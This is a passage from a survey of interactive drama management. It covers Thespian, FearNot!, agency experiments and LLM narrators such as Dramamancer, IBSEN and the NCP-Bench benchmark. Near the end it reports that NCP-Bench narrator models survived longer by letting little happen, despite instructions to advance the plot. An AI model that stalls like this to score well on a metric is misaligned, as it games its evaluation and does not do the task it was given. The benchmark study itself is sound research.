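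To find such surprises early, Thespian simulates players with different goals and beliefs. In five rounds of *Little Red Riding Hood*, a player who took the part of Red and thought the wolf was good could produce 2,456 different stories. The program flagged 181 in which the wolf repeated itself too much, and 72 in which it ate Granny and survived. In one simulated story, the hunter arrived in time to kill the wolf, but Red kept talking to him and the wolf ran away. The author can correct a scene like that, add it to the examples and run the fitting again.

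### Changing a character's mind during play

Si's dissertation adds a director that watches for violations of the author's plot goals and tries to prevent them without making anyone act out of character. In one example, the author wants Red to kill the wolf soon after it eats Granny. The director looks for goal weights that would make her do so and finds none. It then considers changing her beliefs. If Red is beside the wolf and thinks she is stronger, killing it makes sense for her. The director looks for a way to explain her confidence and finds that the hunter could have given her a gun, which would be reasonable for him to do. It accepts the change and has Red walk towards the wolf.

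This differs from ordering Red to attack, because the director has to find a reason that suits her and an event that explains it. But the director still decides what she will do and arranges her mind accordingly. Si says the method's success rate can be quite low in some cases.

The director's restraint is worthwhile only if people care about consistent motives. Si tested this with 286 people recruited online, who watched an animated version of *Little Red Riding Hood* and imagined playing the wolf. In the consistent versions, Red tells the wolf where Granny lives, while in the others the hunter does, which contradicts his motives. Si designed half the stories to have several exciting moments before the climax, and the other half to have only one small early peak before it. Viewers chose which of two curves matched the wolf's experience.

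| Intended shape | Chose two peaks, consistent hunter | Chose two peaks, inconsistent hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Several exciting moments | 34% | 46% |
| Two peaks | 45% | 64% |

Viewers noticed the hunter's odd behaviour, and more of them were unsure whether he would kill the wolf. Si concludes that a broken character can hurt the author's plan. The first row fits this, but in the second row the broken character led more viewers to see the shape the author wanted, presumably because the betrayal was itself dramatic. Si's significance tests also appear to treat the percentages for the consistent stories as exact. An ordinary comparison of the two groups gives p ≈ 0.14 for the first row and p ≈ 0.03 for the second. The study is therefore good evidence that inconsistent motives change how people experience a story, but weaker evidence that they spoil it.

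### Emergent narrative

Ruth Aylett, Sandy Louchart and their collaborators gave characters more independence than any of these systems did. In *Managing Emergent Character-Based Narrative*, they argue that a story that emerges from the choices of the player and the characters has no single correct version to defend, because each participant experiences a different one. They compare this to live-action role-playing, where the organisers try to give everyone a satisfying evening. They object to managers that repair a plot, because characters who exist only to serve it easily end up acting out of role. They want "plot … seen as a guide to what actually happens rather than a strait-jacket".

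Their model for this is the game master, the person who runs the world and the minor characters in a tabletop role-playing game. A game master may plan certain situations for the players to reach but leave the route between them open. To guide the players there, the game master can introduce objects or opponents, give minor characters new goals and decide whether a risky action succeeds.

FearNot!, educational software about bullying, applies a small part of this. Its story facilitator divides the drama into episodes. For each one, it chooses the place and characters, sets the characters' goals, specifies which actions are available to them, and then lets them act. The facilitator monitors everything they do, and if a condition the author specified comes true, it runs a prepared sequence, such as bringing in another character. When the episode's closing conditions are met, it selects another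 episode whose preconditions hold.

A bullying scene can therefore play out in ways that nobody scripted, but the author has already decided who is there, what they want and what they can do. The characters are autonomous within an episode, while the facilitator controls the order of episodes, much as *Façade*'s manager controls the order of beats. The facilitator has no formula for comparing possible stories. Because the pupil doesn't act during an episode, the facilitator only has to handle unpredictable behaviour from the characters.

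A classroom trial of FearNot! could measure whether pupils learned to deal with bullying, but not whether the facilitator steered the story well, because pupils might learn just as much from a fixed set of scenes. Aylett and colleagues describe how the facilitator works but report no comparison with a version that lacks it.

### Characters who judge the drama themselves

The group's second system spreads the job of drama management among the characters. An ordinary character in their software appraises events, which produces emotions, and then chooses an action that suits its goals. In the new version, called double appraisal, the character imagines each action it might reasonably choose as an event that has just happened. It estimates how strongly everyone present would react, and picks the action with the greatest emotional effect on any one of them. These imagined reactions take place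 in a second copy of the character's mind so that they don't alter its real feelings.

Suppose the detective in the country-house mystery asks the nephew about the burned letter. All three of his options suit his goal of avoiding suspicion. The invented numbers show how much he expects each one to change people's emotions.

| Nephew's option | Effect on the nephew | Effect on the gardener | Effect on the detective |
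|---|---|---|---|
| Say he was asleep | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Change the subject | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Accuse the gardener | 4 | 8 | 5 |

He accuses the gardener because 8 is the highest number in the table. He still acts for his own reasons, and no director has told him to start a quarrel. The facilitator uses the same method for events that no character controls. If someone fires a gun, the facilitator can decide whether the bullet kills, wounds or misses based on how strongly each result would affect the characters.

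This all assumes that emotional impact can substitute for dramatic value, which Aylett and colleagues call a hypothesis and don't test. Characters who always choose the most upsetting option would soon become exhausting, and a good story needs quieter moments before a crisis. The system evaluates each action without using earlier ones, so it can't build towards a climax. The group proposed keeping a history of emotional impact to correct this.

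### Whether a story will emerge

The usual objection to independent characters is that they may never produce a worthwhile story. Magerko's example is the film *The Sixth Sense*, in which a man helps a troubled boy and the audience learns only at the end that the man has been dead throughout. Characters pursuing their own goals would be unlikely to produce that twist, so somebody would have to write it into the system, along with every other dramatic device.

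Other researchers working with autonomous characters accept much of this. Arinbjarnar (2011), in *Directed Emergent Drama*, writes that authors have only limited power to shape a drama that emerges from what players and characters do. Si, Marsella and Riedl, in *Interactive Drama Authoring with Plot and Character*, concede that well-structured stories "do not always emerge" from approaches like Thespian's, so they added a planner that outlines the plot and then fitted the characters' goals to that outline.

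Aylett and colleagues reply that emergent narrative involves more than putting characters together and hoping a story results. They compare it with robotics, where machines that followed a fixed plan failed when the world changed and machines that only reacted to their surroundings didn't reliably finish tasks, so engineers combined the two approaches. Role-playing games suggest that a similar combination can work in stories, since a good game master gives players real freedom while still shaping the story. The comparison is fair, but a game master is an experienced person who can tell when players are bored, and Aylett and colleagues admit that neither of their facilitators comes close to that. They also acknowledge that some of the players' freedom is an illusion. If a player destroys an object the story needs, the game master may quietly supply another that serves the same purpose.

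The reply is most persuasive for authors who want lively situations and don't mind how they end. An author who wants the ghost's secret revealed in the last scene needs something closer to IDA or a planner.

*Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues, 2026) shows how far unguided characters can drift. It compared three managers on a *Little Red Riding Hood* story in which the player is the hunter. A language model, GPT-5 mini, interpreted the player's commands and invented new actions when necessary. The first manager accepted these new actions freely and occasionally inserted an event of its own. The second did the same but searched for a way to continue whenever the story got stuck. The third let the characters act for themselves, with the language model choosing each one's actions. GPT-5 mini also played the hunter, in 100 sessions per manager.

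| Manager | Player agency | Author intent | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open generation | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Open generation with repair | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Autonomous characters | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

Player agency here is the share of the player's proposals that the manager applied unchanged. Author intent combines how many of the author's key situations the story included and how much of the action the author had written. Robustness combines how often the story reached its goal and how often chosen actions could be carried out.

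With autonomous characters, almost none of the author's plot survived, although the story was about as likely to keep working as under open generation. The score of 0.04 is low partly because any newly invented event reduces it, even one that suits the story perfectly. The agency score is high partly because the third manager always dealt with the player's command before the characters acted, while the first two sometimes replaced the command with an event. A player whose every command succeeds may still have little influence if three other characters then change the situation. Clerc and colleagues note that they didn't measure the effect of the player's actions or how a person would feel about them.

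The low score for author intent is less surprising because each character received a personality, some motives and the current state of the world, but not the author's key situations. This manager also had no director, facilitator or second appraisal to make up for that. The result therefore applies to characters left entirely alone, which none of the earlier systems tried.

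## People in the manager's role: the Crown study

A drama manager usually has to infer what players want to do from their actions in the game, whereas a game master at a table can ask them. Researchers at the University of Kentucky put people in the drama manager's position by giving them its controls and letting them communicate with the player only through events in the story. The person managing the story and the player then both rated how much agency they had felt. Those ratings are hard to interpret without a definition of agency, and game scholars disagree about how to define it.

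### Wanting what the game allows

Scholars usually credit Janet Murray's *Hamlet on the Holodeck* (1997) with the idea that agency means taking meaningful action and seeing its effect. Murray distinguished agency from mere activity, such as spinning dials and moving pieces in a game of chance, where players choose nothing. Chess players have agency because they choose every move.

Wardrip-Fruin, Mateas and colleagues (2009), in *Agency Reconsidered*, argue that agency occurs when the actions players want to take are among those the game's underlying model supports, and vice versa. Players can have agency without being able to do everything. In the shooting game *Quake*, they can't talk to the monsters, but nothing in the game makes them want to. Many adventure games fall short because they offer plenty to do but no reason to prefer one action over another.

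On this account, a designer can increase agency by supporting more actions or by leading players to want actions the game already supports. A drama manager's hints work in the second way, so steering partly involves setting expectations. When the cook in the country-house mystery mentions that the gardener was up late, the detective has a reason to question him, and the author has already written that scene.

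False expectations can do lasting damage. The 1960s program Eliza imitated a psychotherapist by turning whatever people typed into a reply. It seemed to accept any remark, but a user who asked "Can I ask you for help" got a garbled question back, which exposed how little the program understood. Players of the original *SimCity* also start with mistaken ideas, since the game doesn't allow some things a real city planner could do. But it contains a working model of a city, so they can learn what is possible by experimenting.

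In *Façade*, Grace and Trip react clearly while they press the player to take sides, but players were less sure how to influence the later crisis. One said, "I felt that I could do a lot. I just didn't know what". Many kept consoling and provoking the couple even when this had no effect on the program's model, because their influence earlier in the story had led them to expect more later.

Wardrip-Fruin and colleagues don't count this later feeling as agency. They imagine someone holding a controller in front of a recording of a game that happens to show everything she tries to do, exactly when she tries it. She would feel in control, but they would call that an illusion of agency.

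Accepting every action doesn't guarantee agency either. *Elsewise* (2026), a study of a tool for writing stories that a language model runs, argues that writers can't fully determine which actions the system will support meaningfully. A writer's idea of the player's agency may therefore differ from the player's own. *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a system allows, which a program can compute, from the influence players feel, which only human participants can report.

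### Choices that change nothing

If the feeling of agency is what matters, an author might produce it without writing the branches. Fendt, Harrison and colleagues tested this in *Achieving the Illusion of Agency* (2012) with a short text adventure in which a monster slayer named Stump Junkman has to recover the king's stolen crown. The player makes six choices, each between two options.

In the branching version, two of the six choices lead to different scenes. The other two versions follow a single path, but one acknowledges each choice. For example, a player who picks the forest reads about trekking through dense trees, and one who picks the mountains reads about a narrow, windy path. Both then find the way blocked and face the same next decision. The last version gives the same bland response whatever the player picks, such as "You grab your weapon and head out."

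The researchers built both single-path versions from the most popular route through the branching story. They counted only the 52 players of the branching version who took that route. Another 54 people played the single-path version with acknowledgements, and 44 played the one without. The table gives the p-values for five statements about agency. Values below 0.05 count as significant, and in those cases the version named first scored higher.

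| Statement | Branching vs acknowledged | Acknowledged vs bland | Branching vs bland |
|---|---|---|---|
| My actions were meaningful | 0.141 | 0.160 | 0.015 |
| My actions were important to the story's progress | 0.223 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| I could see the results of my actions | 0.123 | 0.108 | 0.011 |
| Other choices would have changed the story | 0.030 | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| I had control where I wanted it | 0.084 | 0.254 | 0.032 |

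Fendt and colleagues conclude that acknowledging choices preserves most of the sense of agency, since four of the five comparisons with the branching story showed no significant difference. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that the versions are equivalent. On three of the statements, the acknowledged version didn't differ significantly from the branching story or from the version with bland responses, although those two differed from each other. By the same reasoning, acknowledgements would also be equivalent to bland responses. The researchers had predicted that acknowledgements would beat bland responses, but found this on only one statement.

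The groups weren't well matched. Women made up 62% of the branching group, 13% of the acknowledged group and 25% of the bland one. The answers for the branching story also appear to come from the first phase of the experiment, before the researchers began assigning people to versions at random. And the researchers presented the story as a choose-your-own-adventure, which leads people to expect their choices to matter.

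The experiment makes it plausible that a sentence of acknowledgement can replace some branching in a short, fixed-menu story that people play once. It doesn't show that the effect would last through a second game, when a player could take the other path and arrive at the same obstacle. Other choices would not have changed the story in the acknowledged version, and even in one game its players were less convinced that they would have.

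### A game master with a program's controls

*Structure, Agency, and Improvisation in Human-Led Digital Interactive Narrative Exercises* (Fisher, Siler and Ware, 2025) describes a study in an undergraduate game development class. A server anonymously paired students as game master and player, and avoided giving anyone the same partner or role twice in a row.

In their game, *The Crown*, a Bandit has stolen the Crown just before the Heir's coronation. The Heir has promised the player's character, the Adventurer, a royal treasure for returning it. But anyone who activates the Crown's magic inside the palace becomes monarch, so the Bandit, the Guard, the Alchemist or the Adventurer could take the throne instead. In a pilot study the year before, the player's only stated goal was to bring a potion to a sick grandmother, so game masters had little to work out about what the player wanted.

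The player saw only what the Adventurer could see, while the game master saw the whole world, controlled every other character and decided when the player could act. When the player attacked someone, or tried to take an item that its owner wouldn't give up, the game master chose whether the attempt succeeded. Students in this role could therefore make an action fail, as Mimesis could.

The partners couldn't send each other messages, but some actions worked as signals. A game master could make the Adventurer's stomach growl, which had no effect on the state of the game. In ten sessions, game masters did this while food was still available, and in eight of them the player had the Adventurer eat it, often straight away.

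Students rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale, at most once a minute during play and again at the end. One, about structure, was that every action was important and well integrated into the narrative. The other, about agency, was "I feel free to make meaningful choices that will influence this story". Afterwards, students gave reasons for their own actions and guessed their partner's reasons, choosing from a list that included crowning a particular character, adding conflict or suspense, and making a character realistic.

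Twenty-five students played 34 sessions, of which 30 had usable ratings and 24 had explanations from both partners. Final ratings of structure and agency were strongly correlated, at 0.86 for game masters and 0.85 for players. Correlations between partners' ratings ranged from −0.04 to 0.14, and none was significant. A game master who thought a session had gone well therefore had little basis for assuming the player agreed.

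Students were poor at guessing their partners' motives. They were right only about half the time by a loose measure, which counted a guess as right if it shared any reason with the partner's own answer. They averaged 0.36 by a stricter measure, which divided the number of shared reasons by the number of distinct reasons that either person gave. Suppose a player wanted to add conflict and crown the Adventurer, and the game master guessed that the player wanted to add conflict and crown the Bandit. That guess would be right by the loose measure and score 1/3 by the strict one. The students also guessed after the session, when they knew how the story had turned out, which is an advantage a drama manager doesn't have.

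Game masters tended to report more agency after stretches of play in which they had read the player's motives well, with a correlation of 0.33 by the loose measure. This doesn't show that understanding a player gives a game master more influence, because a player who goes along with the game master's plan is easier to read and more satisfying to direct.

### One opinion or two

Fisher and colleagues take the strong correlations as support for their hypothesis that structure and agency aren't in tension, at least within one person's perceptions. That would be good news for authors, because according to the narrative paradox, one comes at the expense of the other. The correlations have simpler explanations, though.

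Students who were enjoying themselves may have agreed with both statements, and bored students with neither. Siler and Ware (2024) raised this problem in *Structure, Agency, and Intent*, their report on the pilot, which collected star ratings from 18 people in 22 sessions. The correlations between structure and agency ratings were 0.83 for game masters and 0.72 for players. Many people had given both qualities the same number of stars, and the researchers suspected that some were rating the story as a whole. *The Crown* replaced the stars with levels of agreement and the correlations stayed high, so the stars were probably not the whole cause. But each quality was still measured by a single statement, and students answered the two together.

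The lack of agreement between partners is easier to explain if the ratings measured general enjoyment than if they measured how good the story was. Two people in the same story should have agreed to some extent about its quality, even though the player saw less of it, but one can have fun while the other doesn't. The comparison is imprecise, however, because with 30 sessions, a correlation of 0.14 between partners' agency ratings is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5.

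Even if students did judge the two qualities separately, the correlation wouldn't rule out a trade-off. Suppose a skilled game master gets 5 for structure and 4 for agency when controlling the story tightly, and 4 and 5 when controlling it loosely. A clumsy game master gets 2 and 1 with tight control, and 1 and 2 with loose control. Both gain structure by giving up agency, yet the correlation across these four invented sessions is +0.8, because the skilled game master does better on both. To test for a trade-off, researchers would have to vary how tightly game masters control the story and compare the ratings. The *Crown* study didn't do this. Its 25 students also filled the 60 places in the analysed sessions, so a few who habitually give high or low ratings could each have affected the result several times.

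### Offers and refusals

The session logs show more about how steering goes wrong. Fisher and colleagues interpret them using ideas from improvised theatre. Magerko, Manzoul and colleagues observe in *An Empirical Study of Cognition and Theatrical Improvisation* that improvising actors create a story in real time without explicit coordination. Improvisers call anything an actor says or does on stage an offer, because its effect depends on what the others make of it. The best-known rule, "yes, and", is to accept an offer and add to it.

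The opposite is blocking. In an example from Hoopla Impro's *Improv Glossary*, one actor welcomes a captain aboard, and the other replies that he isn't the captain and there is no ship, which leaves the first actor with nothing to build on.

A game master can make a theft fail without blocking the story in this way. The player offers "the Adventurer steals the sword", and the game master replaces it with "the Adventurer tries to steal the sword and fails". The attempt is now part of the story, and the other characters can react to it.

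In session 22, the Adventurer stole a key from the Guard and then tried to take the Guard's longsword, but the game master made the second theft fail. The Guard responded by swinging at the Adventurer, but missed. Since game masters chose whether attacks hit, the miss looks like a warning. The player ignored it and used the key to lock up the Heir. The Guard then attacked again and killed the Adventurer, which ended the story.

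In session 15, the game master let the player succeed and then took away the results. The player wanted to complete the Heir's quest and bought a key that could have helped, but the Alchemist stole it. The player then stole an invisibility potion from the Alchemist, drank it, took the Guard's longsword and killed the Bandit, who had the Crown. But the Guard took the Crown from the body before the Adventurer could.

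The game master meant the Guard to be a rival for the throne, but nothing had happened between the Guard and the Adventurer to make the player care about that rivalry. The Adventurer waited, sold the longsword to the Heir and wandered off into the wilderness. From then on, the player said that every action was meant to add conflict, killed all the other characters, collected every item and took the throne. The player's final agency rating was the lowest possible, even though this player had probably changed the story more than most. Apparently, having a large effect on events did not make up for a lack of progress in the quest.

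Players' sense of agency fell at some point in 13 of the 29 completed sessions. Being locked up or refused an action sometimes caused the drop, but ratings often recovered quickly once the player had another way forward. The pilot gives no sign that refusals are harmful in themselves. Players whose game masters refused a larger share of their attempts tended to report slightly more agency, though Siler and Ware found that this could easily be due to chance.

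In nine sessions, the game master also lost their sense of agency. At the start of session 32, the game master made the Bandit kill and rob the Alchemist in front of the Adventurer. The game master wanted the Bandit to help the Adventurer to the throne, and gave their sense of agency the top rating when the player agreed to buy the Crown from him. The player then attacked the Bandit, and the rating fell to neutral. The game master may have thought of the Bandit as an ally while unintentionally teaching the player to see him as a murderer.

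Expectations may also explain why players reacted differently to poison. In two sessions, the player's sense of agency fell after the Adventurer drank an invisibility potion without knowing it was poisoned. In two others, the Adventurer ate poisoned food and the player's rating didn't fall. Poisoned food is a familiar danger in stories about a contested throne, whereas a player who drinks an invisibility potion expects to become invisible. Four sessions are too few to establish this, but Wardrip-Fruin and colleagues would predict this pattern.

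## Language models as drama managers: Dramamancer and NCP-Bench

The student game masters in *The Crown* could respond sensibly to moves they had not planned for. Earlier drama managers needed someone to write a rule, a beat or a symbolic action in advance for whatever the player might do. Even *Façade*, which let players type anything, could respond only with prewritten material. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given, needs no such preparation. If the detective in the country-house mystery types that she is hiding the scrap of letter in the cook's bread bin, the model can write what the cook does about it.

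*Drama Llama* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), however, describes two common faults in stories that a language model runs by itself. Events keep happening without leading anywhere, and the model accepts almost anything the player suggests, including suggestions that ruin the author's idea. If the detective announces that the nephew has already confessed, the model may write the confession. Recent systems therefore give the model some of the author's plot, and researchers have begun to measure how well the model follows it.

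### Conditions in plain English

Sun and colleagues built Drama Llama at the AI company Midjourney. It uses storylets, which are small pieces of a story, each with a condition for when it can be used. Storylets are much older than language models, and their conditions used to be logical formulas. For example, a character in a mystery might have to be in an "angry" state before she could accuse the murderer. Writers spent much of their time getting these formulas right.

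In Drama Llama, the author writes the condition as an ordinary question, such as "Has Sepideh noticed Byron withdrawing from the conversation?" Each question has a list of stage directions. The first time the answer is yes, Sepideh raises her voice to ask Byron if he feels all right. The next time she angrily suggests that he go and rest, and the third time she takes his plate to the sink. Language models play the characters. After every line, a simple drama manager asks a language model the author's yes-or-no questions in order. The manager stops at the first yes and adds the next stage direction from that question's list to the story.

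Six experienced authors each wrote two stories with it, one on any subject and one using *Façade*'s premise. They needed only three or four storylets per story on average. All six found their *Façade*-based story coherent, but only three thought it showed original ideas. One author reported that the system didn't detect conditions as expected, and that keeping them consistent took too much attention away from everything else. As *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, the system's responsiveness depends on how the model interprets the conditions.

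The study probably overstates how well Drama Llama works, because the authors rated their own work and picked a run they were satisfied with. Nobody else played the stories. Even so, the quarrels were flawed, because the visiting friend became more and more reasonable and the arguments cooled into calm discussion. One author objected that people don't recover so quickly from a huge fight. The language model seems to have had a bias towards reconciliation that no author had asked for, whereas *Façade*'s rules favoured conflict.

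### One turn of Dramamancer

The team's next system, Dramamancer, presents the story as a visual novel, with character portraits against a painted background and text below. The player types what her character says and does. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Design Techniques for LLM-Powered Interactive Storytelling* that the story's author must supply a writing style, character descriptions, and one or more scenes. Each scene has a setting, an opening line that always appears word for word, and a set of storylets.

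A storylet has a condition, an instruction to the language model and, optionally, effects that the program carries out itself. Effects can add or remove characters, change the scene or advance the plot to the next act. These storylets are invented examples for the country-house mystery.

| Condition | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The detective asks anyone about burned paper | The cook lets slip that the gardener was up late | None |
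| The detective accuses someone in front of the household | The accused person demands proof and the others take sides | The scene moves to the library |
| Fallback: eight turns pass without another storylet | The gardener says he has something on his conscience | The gardener enters |

A turn then runs as follows.

1. The player types that she rakes through the ashes and asks the cook who has been burning things.
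2. The program sends the story so far to a language model, along with the conditions for the current scene. The model returns a list of the conditions that now hold, in this case the first one.
3. The program carries out any effects and inserts the storylet's instruction into the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it writes.
4. The model writes the next line. Its standing orders are to respond closely to what the player has just done and to work the instruction in naturally, over several lines if necessary. The cook says that she burns nothing but toast, and then wonders aloud what the gardener was doing up at midnight.
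5. The model also indicates whether to pause for the player. If nothing much has happened since she last typed, it writes another line first.

The older systems lacked step 2. The player never used the words "burned paper", and the author didn't have to list the ways she might ask. If she keeps admiring the roses, no condition comes true, and after eight turns the fallback storylet sends the gardener to her. Nelson and Mateas had suggested a similar remedy for lulls in *Anchorhead*.

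The author controls some parts of this more firmly than others. Ordinary code carries out the effects, so the scene will certainly move to the library once the program has the signal. An instruction is only one of the model's inputs, and the model may follow it clumsily or too late. The signal depends on the model's judgement in step 2. If the detective says she doesn't care who burned what, the model might still count that as asking about it.

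Dramamancer also doesn't look ahead or keep a planner's list of facts. Suppose the detective shoots the gardener. The model can write a convincing death, but the fallback storylet depends only on a count of idle turns. Eight turns later, the program would bring the dead man back into the scene and instruct the model to have him say what is on his conscience. To prevent this, the author has to foresee the shooting and write a storylet that moves the story into a scene without him. Mimesis would have detected the threat to its plan automatically, but it couldn't have interpreted the question about the ashes.

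Dramamancer is open source, and dozens of authors have used it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *An Authoring Framework for LLM-Based Drama Managers*, compare it with a similar system called Orchid, in which the author maps out the possible states of the story and the conditions for moving between them. *Towards Self-Evolving Narrative Systems* (2026) describes a system that fixes even more of the story in advance. The system prompts a model to write out the author's main storyline around a series of key questions, and the resulting scripted branches give the story a fixed structure that limits drift.

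There is little evidence yet of how well Dramamancer works. In their design paper, Wang and colleagues list what an evaluation should measure, including whether storylets fire at the right moments and whether players feel that their input matters, but they give no results.

### Directors and actors

One language model speaks for every character in Dramamancer. *IBSEN* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between a director and a cast of actors, all of them language models. The author supplies a list of objectives, such as an assistant telling Hedda that a press conference is about to start. The director writes an outline that leads to the next objective, then turns it into a few lines of script.

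The director gives each actor the outline, a short synopsis of the coming line and a few keywords. It withholds the full line because Han and colleagues found that actors often repeated their lines unchanged, but it provides some guidance because actors without any might lead the plot away from its objective. The director then checks whether the conversation has reached the objective. It writes a new outline and script every time the player acts, unless the player's action completes the objective.

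The test story was a modern adaptation of Ibsen's *Hedda Gabler* with 14 objectives. Han and colleagues ran it ten times without a player, using GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. In 11 of the 140 cases, the conversation had not reached the objective after nine turns, so the program marked it as complete and moved on. Human judges agreed with 82% of the director's decisions that an objective was complete, and the director recognised 72% of the completions the judges identified. Wrongly marking an objective as complete is more harmful than missing a completion, since the following scenes may depend on something that never happened.

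The researchers then played a journalist at the press conference in five more runs. The director usually reached its objectives when the journalist seldom acted, but was less likely to reach them within the turn limit when he acted often. The researchers had already forbidden him to act twice in a row because constant rewriting disrupted the plot.

IBSEN's characters were also too nice. In one scene, Hedda should have been devastated that her husband was taking over her dead lover's work, but she congratulated him. In other runs she might confess to burning the lover's notebook. GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, made fewer things up but was still too positive. Han and colleagues suspect that safety measures in commercial models cause this. If so, an author who wants a manipulative heroine has to work around the developer's intentions as well as the player's.

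*OPEN-THEATRE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with two others. In one, a single model handles the plot and every character. In the other, a director guides a shared actor, one model that makes the decisions for the whole cast. AI-simulated players with ten personalities played through three scripts, and GPT-4o rated the transcripts from 1 to 5. These are the results for the versions with a memory system.

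| Design | Consistent characters | Coordination between characters | Following the plot | Seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everything | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 16.8 |
| Director and separate actors | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 40.6 |
| Director and one shared actor | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 25.0 |

Separate actors had the most consistent personalities but coordinated worst and followed the plot least. Mateas and Stern had argued against autonomous characters on much the same grounds 20 years earlier. The ratings come from a single AI judge and simulated players, so differences of a few tenths may mean little.

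### Concordia's game master

Google DeepMind's Concordia also puts a language model in charge of a world where other language models play the people, but usually for research into how people behave. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) takes the idea of a game master from tabletop role-playing games. Each simulated person says in ordinary language what they are trying to do. The game master decides what happens, writes a statement of it and tells the others what they can observe. It also tracks quantities that matter to the experiment, such as money, and can refuse a payment that someone can't afford.

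In a later version, the designer assembles the game master from reusable parts. Some are ordinary code and others are questions to the language model, so the designer can fix certain rules and let the model improvise the rest. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, identify three purposes for such a system: comparing AI models fairly, telling good stories and simulating real social processes. For a story, the game master can act as a "narrative director", perhaps by telling the villain, but not the hero, what will happen in the third act. They warn that no scenario serves all three purposes equally well. For example, a game master that changes the outcome of a fight to improve the story simulates the real world poorly.

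*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) uses Concordia to simulate laboratory experiments in psychology. The simulated people can describe any action, but the game master keeps the results within the experiment's procedure. Its job is easier than a drama manager's in one respect, because although it has to decide what is possible at each stage, it doesn't have to protect a plot or steer anyone towards an ending.

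Refusing actions is also one way to handle players who try to steer a model away from its plot through conversation. *CriticaLLM* (2026) describes an automated game master for tabletop games in which a language model judges whether each player's action fits both the rules and the story. The quality of the game depends on those judgments, much as Dramamancer depends on the model that evaluates its conditions.

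### Turning films into rules

All these systems rely on a language model to respect what the story has already established. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, tests how reliably models do this. Its benchmark, NCP-Bench (short for "narrative commitment preservation"), contains interactive stories based on 100 films.

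A language model first turned each film's synopsis into a specification, which human experts reviewed and corrected. On average, a specification has about 17 initial facts, 12 commitments and 15 ordered plot steps. There are three kinds of commitment. An ordering rule requires one event to happen before another, an invariant must remain true for part of the story, and an achievement is a goal the story must reach. In *Iron Man*, the player is the arms manufacturer Tony Stark. One initial fact is that he hasn't begun to build any armour. An ordering rule requires his captors to put him to work in their workshop before he secretly builds it there, and an invariant requires that they not know about the project until a later step.

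Each turn involves a player, a narrator and auditors, all language models. The player has instructions to be as difficult as possible without leaving the fiction, for instance by making accusations without evidence or trying to skip ahead, and it sees only what a human player would see. The narrator, which is the model under test, receives the current facts, the commitments, the current plot step and its own earlier responses, and writes up to 150 words.

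The auditors then check the response for three kinds of conflict: contradicting an established fact, breaking a commitment, or ignoring what the player did. The narrator may block an action, but it must acknowledge the attempt and explain the result. If an auditor finds a conflict, another check has to confirm it, and a single confirmed conflict ends the story. Otherwise, the auditors update the list of facts and record any progress, and the next turn begins. A story succeeds if it reaches all its goals, and it can last at most 100 turns.

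Suppose Stark announces on the first turn that he is putting on his armour and flying away. If the narrator describes the take-off, it contradicts the facts and skips the workshop. It could instead have him reach for a suit that doesn't exist while the demonstration he came for continues.

### Surviving without getting anywhere

GPT-5.2 was the best narrator, with 42% of its stories still free of conflict after 20 turns. If the risk were the same on every turn, about one response in 24 would introduce a conflict. The test is strict because a single conflict ends the story. A live game would usually continue, and *Façade*'s players often found excuses for its mistakes. The survival rate therefore measures consistency, not how many games a player would consider spoiled.

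Ma and colleagues tested six models. A response can contain more than one kind of conflict, so the last three columns can add up to more than 100%.

| Narrator | Average turns | Plot covered | Contradicted a fact | Broke a commitment | Ignored the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
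| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66% | 54% | 11% |

GPT-5.2 lasted longest but covered the least of the plot: 9.9%, or about one and a half of the 15 steps in a story of average length. Kimi-K2.5 got slightly further in 3 turns than GPT-5.2 did in 33. In *Iron Man*, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns and completed one of 13 steps, the same number as two models that failed on their second turn.

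A narrator can evidently survive by letting very little happen, since it then says less that could cause a contradiction. The narrators stalled even though their instructions made advancing the current plot step the highest priority. Anyone who chose a drama manager for its survival rate alone might therefore get one that barely advances the plot.

The same trade-off appeared when a human author took over as narrator of *Iron Man* with an adversarial player. In one session, the author completed all 13 steps and every required goal in 19 turns without a conflict. In another, the author aimed to survive as long as possible and lasted the full 100 turns, but completed only five steps. These sessions show that the task is possible, at least for one film and one skilled person.

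All six models now have stronger successors, so the scores reflect what narrators could do around the start of 2026 and don't establish the limits of what language models can do. But the difference between surviving and making progress comes from how the test works, so it would also affect how we interpret a newer model's score.

### How the narrators failed

The most common failure was contradiction. In the *Alien* story, a narrator had established that Dallas was on the bridge, then described him standing in a doorway and said he wasn't on the bridge. Other failures gave away the plot too early. Indiana Jones complained about snakes in the opening temple, although his phobia was supposed to appear in a later scene. His line is famous from the film, so the model may have been drawing on its memory of it. Han and colleagues had changed the surnames in *Hedda Gabler* to keep the model from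 recognising the characters. Some of NCP-Bench's difficulty may therefore come from using well-known films, and an original story might cause fewer errors of this kind.

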